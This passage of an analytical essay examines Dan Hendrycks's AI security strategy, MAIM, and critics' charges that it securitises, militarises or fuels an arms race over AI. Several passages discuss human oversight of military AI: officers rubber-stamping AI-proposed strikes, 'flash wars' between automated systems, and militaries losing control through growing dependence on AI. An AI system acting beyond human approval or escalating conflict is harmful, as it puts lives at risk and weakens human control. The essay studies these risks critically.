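Hendrycks wants armed forces to adopt AI quickly. He and his colleagues point out that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War but Germany made better use of it in the Second. A country might likewise invent a superior weapon with AI but lack the factories to build it.

Their most concrete military recommendation is about drones. Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone parts, which China could withhold during a war. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it would be "extremely bad news" if the United States had not made substantial progress within two years on securing its drone supply chain or its capacity to build drones. This concern doesn't depend on superintelligence, because drones already matter in Ukraine and a country would want a secure supply of them even if AI progress stopped.

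Large numbers of autonomous drones could also start fights that nobody intended, for example by straying towards a disputed border or misreading an ambiguous signal. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest crisis hotlines and routine exchanges between rival militaries, as in the Cold War. A hotline would let one government explain that a drone had malfunctioned before the other retaliated, as long as officials on both sides still had time to talk.

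They also recommend using AI for cyberattacks and for command and control, the system through which commanders follow a battle and give orders. AI can sort through information from land, sea, air and computer networks faster than human officers, and it could let a military carry out many more cyberattacks at lower cost. His deterrence plan also relies on cyberattacks.

The speed of AI makes human oversight difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues write that an officer who has to approve hundreds of AI-proposed actions an hour may just click "accept, accept, accept". They conclude that having a human approve every minor engagement may be less important than requiring explicit human approval for any attack that is severe or likely to escalate. This would save human attention for the most important decisions.

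Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about what they call a "flash war". The name refers to the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes while automated systems did much of the trading. In a flash war, an AI would make a small mistake, the enemy's AI would respond, and the exchange could become destructive before any human had time to intervene. Requiring a human to approve the more serious attacks could break this chain.

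But a flash war starts with the minor actions that Hendrycks might let machines take alone. The safeguard works only if the system can detect when a minor engagement is about to become serious, and whether it does often depends on politics. Shooting down a surveillance drone may be routine in one place and start a war in another. The enemy might also see a hundred small attacks, none of which needs approval, as one large attack. And if the other side's machines act without human approval, an officer who takes time to decide may lose the battle.

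Hendrycks and his co-authors see part of this danger. Elsewhere in the same paper, they warn that armed forces could lose control of AI through a series of decisions that each look sensible and save time or money, until every country depends on it too much to remove it. Governments that followed their military advice would be making some of those decisions. They would answer that a country without military AI would lose to one that has it. That may be true, but the same pressure is why oversight is likely to weaken, and their advice does little to prevent that.

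Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

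Bessent's version covers more decisions than Hendrycks's proposal, which might let machines handle minor engagements alone. But it may require less human control over each decision. A general who sets the rules for a drone swarm in the morning is arguably "involved" in everything it does that day, whereas Hendrycks wants a human to explicitly approve each serious attack. The two governments could satisfy him by defining which attacks need explicit approval.

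### His ties to companies and governments

Both of Hendrycks's co-authors also had defence connections. Schmidt was the first chair of the National Security Commission on AI and has long pressed the Pentagon to adopt AI-enabled systems such as autonomous drone swarms. Wang founded Scale AI, which held defence contracts. He left in June 2025 to become chief AI officer at Meta, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*.

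Hendrycks's company roles were advisory. Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, reported the first, at xAI, in July 2023. He took $1 a year and no equity, and a Singapore conference still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025. By November 2024, less than four months before the strategy paper appeared, he was also advising Scale AI for $12 a year, again without equity. He told Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that he and the company had spent the past year collaborating on research and evaluating the safety and capabilities of models. He did not mention military work. Goldman suggested that his closeness to Musk might help Scale strengthen its links with the incoming Trump administration, but this was her inference about the company's interests, not something he had said he would do.

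These token salaries make money an unlikely motive for the two roles. But he did have a stake in another company, Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. During the fight over California's SB 1047, critics objected that the bill would create demand for such tools. Goldman reports that he responded by promising to sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

In late 2026 Hendrycks said that he no longer advised AI companies. His independence from them mattered more by then because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was publicly criticising Anthropic, a competitor of xAI. On 18 November CAIS joined a statement attacking Anthropic's reputation for safety, and announced this in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

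Hendrycks has also taken his proposals directly to the US government. In March 2025 he told Frazier that he had been in Washington the week before to discuss the strategy paper, including in the "Eisenhower building", which houses much of the White House staff. He said that national security officials interested in AI had responded well and that Congress was generally further behind, but he did not name the people he met. This is his own account of a few meetings, and it does not show that he has worked for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, or that either has adopted his plan.

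CAIS's lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, also promoted the plan. In its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, executive director Varun Krovi called the paper "a call to action" and told policymakers to carry it out. He endorsed the whole strategy, including deterrence by threatened sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more careful about deterrence and denies that it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

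Hendrycks also sought out audiences interested in defence. The day after Lawfare published his interview, the conservative newspaper The Washington Times (2025) reported on his appearance on its national security podcast, *Threat Status*. He compared his plan with American strategy in the Cold War, but also talked about training AI to follow the values of a randomly chosen citizens' assembly. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation, the news service of another conservative outlet, that security officials had easily understood that an AI able to cure diseases might also create them.

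Hendrycks also thought that advocates would achieve more by getting their governments to act than by pressing AI companies. He told Frazier that competition largely determines what these companies do, whatever their leaders believe, and that pressure might get them to spend another one per cent of their budgets on safety research.

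## Does the security framing militarise AI safety?

Critics complain that Hendrycks is bringing AI safety under military influence by appealing to security officials. They often conflate the charges of securitisation, militarisation and feeding an arms race. He plainly securitises AI and recommends some militarisation, but it is harder to say whether he feeds an arms race.

Securitising an issue means presenting it as a threat to the state's survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Scholars of international relations use the word to stress that people choose which problems to treat this way. Hendrycks clearly talks about AI in these terms, but it is much harder to show that this led officials to take decisions away from civilian bodies.

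Militarisation means growing military use of AI and growing defence influence over AI research and policy. Evidence of it would be new weapons programmes, defence contracts, or research that changed direction to suit the armed forces. An arms race requires at least two sides, each speeding up because it fears the other, so a critic alleging one would have to show China reacting to the United States or the reverse.

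A government could track AI chips as it tracks uranium without giving its army new weapons. An army could also buy drones for an ordinary war when nobody claims that AI threatens the state's survival.

### Securitisation

In their TIME article, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that a country about to gain superintelligence "would amount to a national security emergency for its rivals". Anton Leicht replied in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a week after the strategy paper came out. He argued that AI does not have to become a national security issue, and that papers that assume otherwise help to make it one.

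Leicht describes securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project at one end, energy production in the middle and the internet near the other end. AI moves towards the Manhattan Project end as decisions about it pass from civilians and businesses to the security establishment. In March 2025 he thought it had not moved far. AI contracts were a tiny part of the American defence budget. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian risks and benefits. Beijing seemed to treat its AI companies more like car makers than arms contractors. Private investors were already paying for AI progress, so governments had less reason to take over than they had with the atomic bomb.

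Leicht thinks several groups gain from predicting securitisation, even if they also have honest worries. Leading AI companies get protection from new competitors, and defence contractors get business. Safety advocates get a message that might appeal to Republicans, who have little appetite for regulating a commercial product. Other organisations then adopt the language of security to keep up, and the prediction starts to come true.

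He expects this to do harm. Officials could dismiss outside experts for not knowing secret information, and could keep important decisions from the public. Once the Pentagon had budgets and contracts for AI, the change would be very hard to reverse. Unequal access to AI could lead to conflict between countries, and the American industry could become less competitive. Militaries racing to develop AI could also be even more careless about safety than companies doing the same.

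Some of Leicht's evidence soon went out of date. By August 2025 the American military had signed deals with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to an update to *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on an AI safety forum. The White House's decision in 2026 not to release its framework for evaluating frontier AI is the kind of secrecy Leicht feared. But these events fit Hendrycks's view at least as well as Leicht's, since Hendrycks holds that states will treat AI as a security matter whatever researchers say. Showing that the security framing is a self-fulfilling prophecy would require evidence that officials acted because of papers like Hendrycks's. He has described meetings in Washington, but not any decision that resulted from them.

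Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare attacks on its data centres, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. This is convincing about spying and contingency plans. It is less convincing as a reason to think governments will come to see sabotaging a commercial data centre as legitimate, which they would have to do for MAIM to become an accepted doctrine.

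Hendrycks seems to think persuasion matters. He told Frazier that "the main thing is socializing it", so that decision-makers would already understand the strategy when AI became a pressing issue. Deterrence also depends on what governments believe, so by explaining MAIM to them, Hendrycks is changing the situation he describes as well as forecasting it.

None of this makes securitisation a mistake. The framing works best for nonproliferation, where the United States already restricts exports of AI chips. Tracking those chips more closely is more like ordinary enforcement than emergency rule, and someone who thinks MAIM is unworkable can still support better tracking. Leicht would rather have legislators handle AI's risks as they would those of any civilian technology, but Hendrycks tried that in California in 2024 and lost. A civilian approach may still be better, but it's understandable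 that he looked for another one.

### Militarisation

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of helping to put unsafe AI into the armed forces. The institute quoted Khlaaf as saying that the push for military AI puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

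They offer Chauncey Starr as an example of how to do better. Starr was a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for particular systems. On one standard scale, a safety system may fail between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of the times it is needed at the strictest level, and between 1 and 10 per cent at the loosest.

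Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have justified them with an unproven arms race and speculative existential risks. They call this "safety revisionism" because it borrows the vocabulary of safety engineering but changes the meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific environment, but AI developers use the term for much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. They also rely on general tests of ability, which are weak evidence of whether a model can identify a target in the confusion of war.

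Their most concrete examples come from the war in Gaza. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models are known to be inaccurate in Arabic. An algorithm also used data from mobile phone towers to estimate how many civilians were near a target, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone. These examples are good reasons to test military AI on the specific task it will perform, but they are unrelated to Hendrycks.

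Khlaaf and West attribute very little to Hendrycks. They never name him or Schmidt in their text. They cite the TIME article three times, always alongside other works, including an article by Matt Pottinger and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Twice, they attribute to these works the view that adopting AI quickly "above all else" is a marker of American superiority over China. The third time, they write that AI safety proponents use the need for such superiority to justify likely harm to soldiers and civilians. When they first say that people use the arms race to throw out established safety frameworks, they cite Amodei and Pottinger but not Hendrycks and Schmidt.

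In their TIME article, Hendrycks and Schmidt treat AI as a contest with China and call for more capacity for cyberattacks, more surveillance of rival projects and sturdier supply chains for military technology. But they say nothing about adopting military AI faster or lowering safety standards, so the article does not support either claim.

Khlaaf and West would have found better evidence in the strategy paper, where Hendrycks and colleagues do want armed forces to adopt AI rapidly, if also prudently. Their main safeguard requires a human to approve the most serious attacks, but it doesn't limit how often the AI may be wrong. An officer could follow this rule and still approve a strike on a school that the system had misidentified as a barracks. Limits on error rates like those Khlaaf and West want would help, and Hendrycks could accept them and lose nothing from his strategy except some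 speed.

Defence influence over research is a separate worry. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments*, which does not name Hendrycks, points out that the usual methods for making a model refuse harmful requests can instil almost any values. A defence ministry could use the same methods to make a model more willing to write cyberweapons or propaganda. The post compares military secrecy to a one-way mirror, because the armed forces can use all public safety research but the public can't see what they do with it. Most new work on alignment (making AIs behave as intended) would then also help to build what the post calls "anti-aligned" models.

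This is plausible, but the mirror makes it nearly impossible to check. The post shows that companies have made deals with the military, but not that anyone has built such a model. The argument would apply to public safety research even if Hendrycks had never mentioned national security. Hendrycks's own case is more direct. He openly recommends AI for cyberattacks, and a model trained to refuse all help with hacking would be useless for that.

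Hendrycks does favour some militarisation in the plain sense of the word, because his proposals on drones, cyberattacks and command would give armed forces more AI. His proposals on chips, model weights and developers' legal responsibility would not, and a government could adopt them without the others. The article that Khlaaf and West cite does not support the harsher accusation that he wants to weaken the safety standards for weapons.

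### An arms race

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that America must lead in superintelligence. Critics objected that national security is not the same as international security. They argued that a country that seeks dominance to protect itself frightens others into arming or allying against it, which may leave everyone less safe.

This criticism only partly applies to Hendrycks. MAIM is meant to prevent any state, including the United States, from gaining a monopoly, and he rejects an American Manhattan Project for much the same reason as these critics. He told Frazier that states might eventually allow a superintelligence project if it were more multilateral or clearly shared the benefits.

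But he and his allies also promise American advantage. In TIME, he and Schmidt described MAIM as designed partly to "maintain strategic advantage", and the CAIS Action Fund told policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership". A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that a plan sold this way was meant to keep the two countries equal.

The journalist Robert Wright pressed Hendrycks on this in a podcast interview quoted in *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, a critical forum post. Hendrycks said that he did not see the paper as "very hawkish" and was not trying to crush either superpower. Wright replied that he thought the policies Hendrycks favoured were doing that, but that he might be wrong. The post also raises the question of why chips that are too dangerous for China are safe in American hands. Hendrycks's usual answer, that nonproliferation is aimed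 at terrorists, does not explain the export controls on China that he also supports.

The same post complains that the strategy paper treats blackmail, cyberattacks and missile strikes as the default, yet dismisses a negotiated halt as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, though their wording did become more careful. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which Hendrycks posted on 5 March 2025, says that countries "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", whereas the April version of the strategy paper says that they may *threaten* to.

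The change makes it clearer that he wants states to threaten attacks rather than carry them out. But a threat is credible only if the state is able to act on it. Hendrycks told Frazier that the United States should get better at spying on foreign AI programmes and should develop cyberattacks against data centres and the power plants around them, so that it would not have to use missiles. He is therefore recommending a policy as well as describing what states will do anyway. If the United States built these weapons, China would have another reason to build its own.

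Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements. They argue that governments will not rush to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could provide one. This answers the complaint about diplomacy better than the strategy paper's brief dismissal of a halt does, because it treats threats as a way to get an enforceable deal.

The Cold War offers some support for this, but the timing is discouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences about 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, when both had already built huge arsenals. MAIM is meant to last only for some years, so the United States and China would have to reach an agreement much faster.

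Several of Hendrycks's recommendations, such as inspections and leaving AI projects open to sabotage, would slow a race. Others would speed up competition in other areas. He told Frazier that the great powers could compete in robotics, AI chips or drones instead. A contest over drones is also an arms race, and people would die in wars fought with those drones, but the contest is much less likely to leave one country in control of all the others. That is a good exchange if superintelligence is as dangerous as Hendrycks thinks, but if it is far off, following his advice would mostly produce more drones and cyberweapons.

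His comparisons with nuclear weapons could also make a race worse. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear arms race. They preferred to compare AI with nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of disruption that might follow a nuclear war, because AI already does gradual damage through disinformation and polarisation.

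They were writing about the 2023 extinction statement, a year before MAIM existed, and Hendrycks has since answered part of their objection. He told Frazier that he chose the acronym mainly to allude to MAD and that the two differed in many ways. He also warned against thinking about AI in an all-or-nothing way, and preferred to ask when a model gains a particular dangerous skill. Expert virology, for example, would probably not give the great powers a reason to sabotage each other. His escalation ladder is meant to give states options short of war. But the fear of a strategic monopoly is still close to all-or-nothing, because the first country to gain one would win everything.

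Press coverage can leave out such qualifications. The Washington Times began its report on Hendrycks's podcast appearance by saying that superintelligent AI "threatens to kick off a new technological Cold War".

China's reaction matters more to this charge than the reaction of American newspapers. Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that he did not think China had been considering the idea. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition, which suggests that they did not share Hendrycks's picture of a sudden race. It would be hard to blame Hendrycks for Chinese military programmes that started before he wrote. But if Chinese leaders do not yet think this way, an American doctrine of sabotage could lead them to. The charge would become much stronger if Beijing moved its data centres underground or expanded its cyber forces and gave MAIM as the reason.
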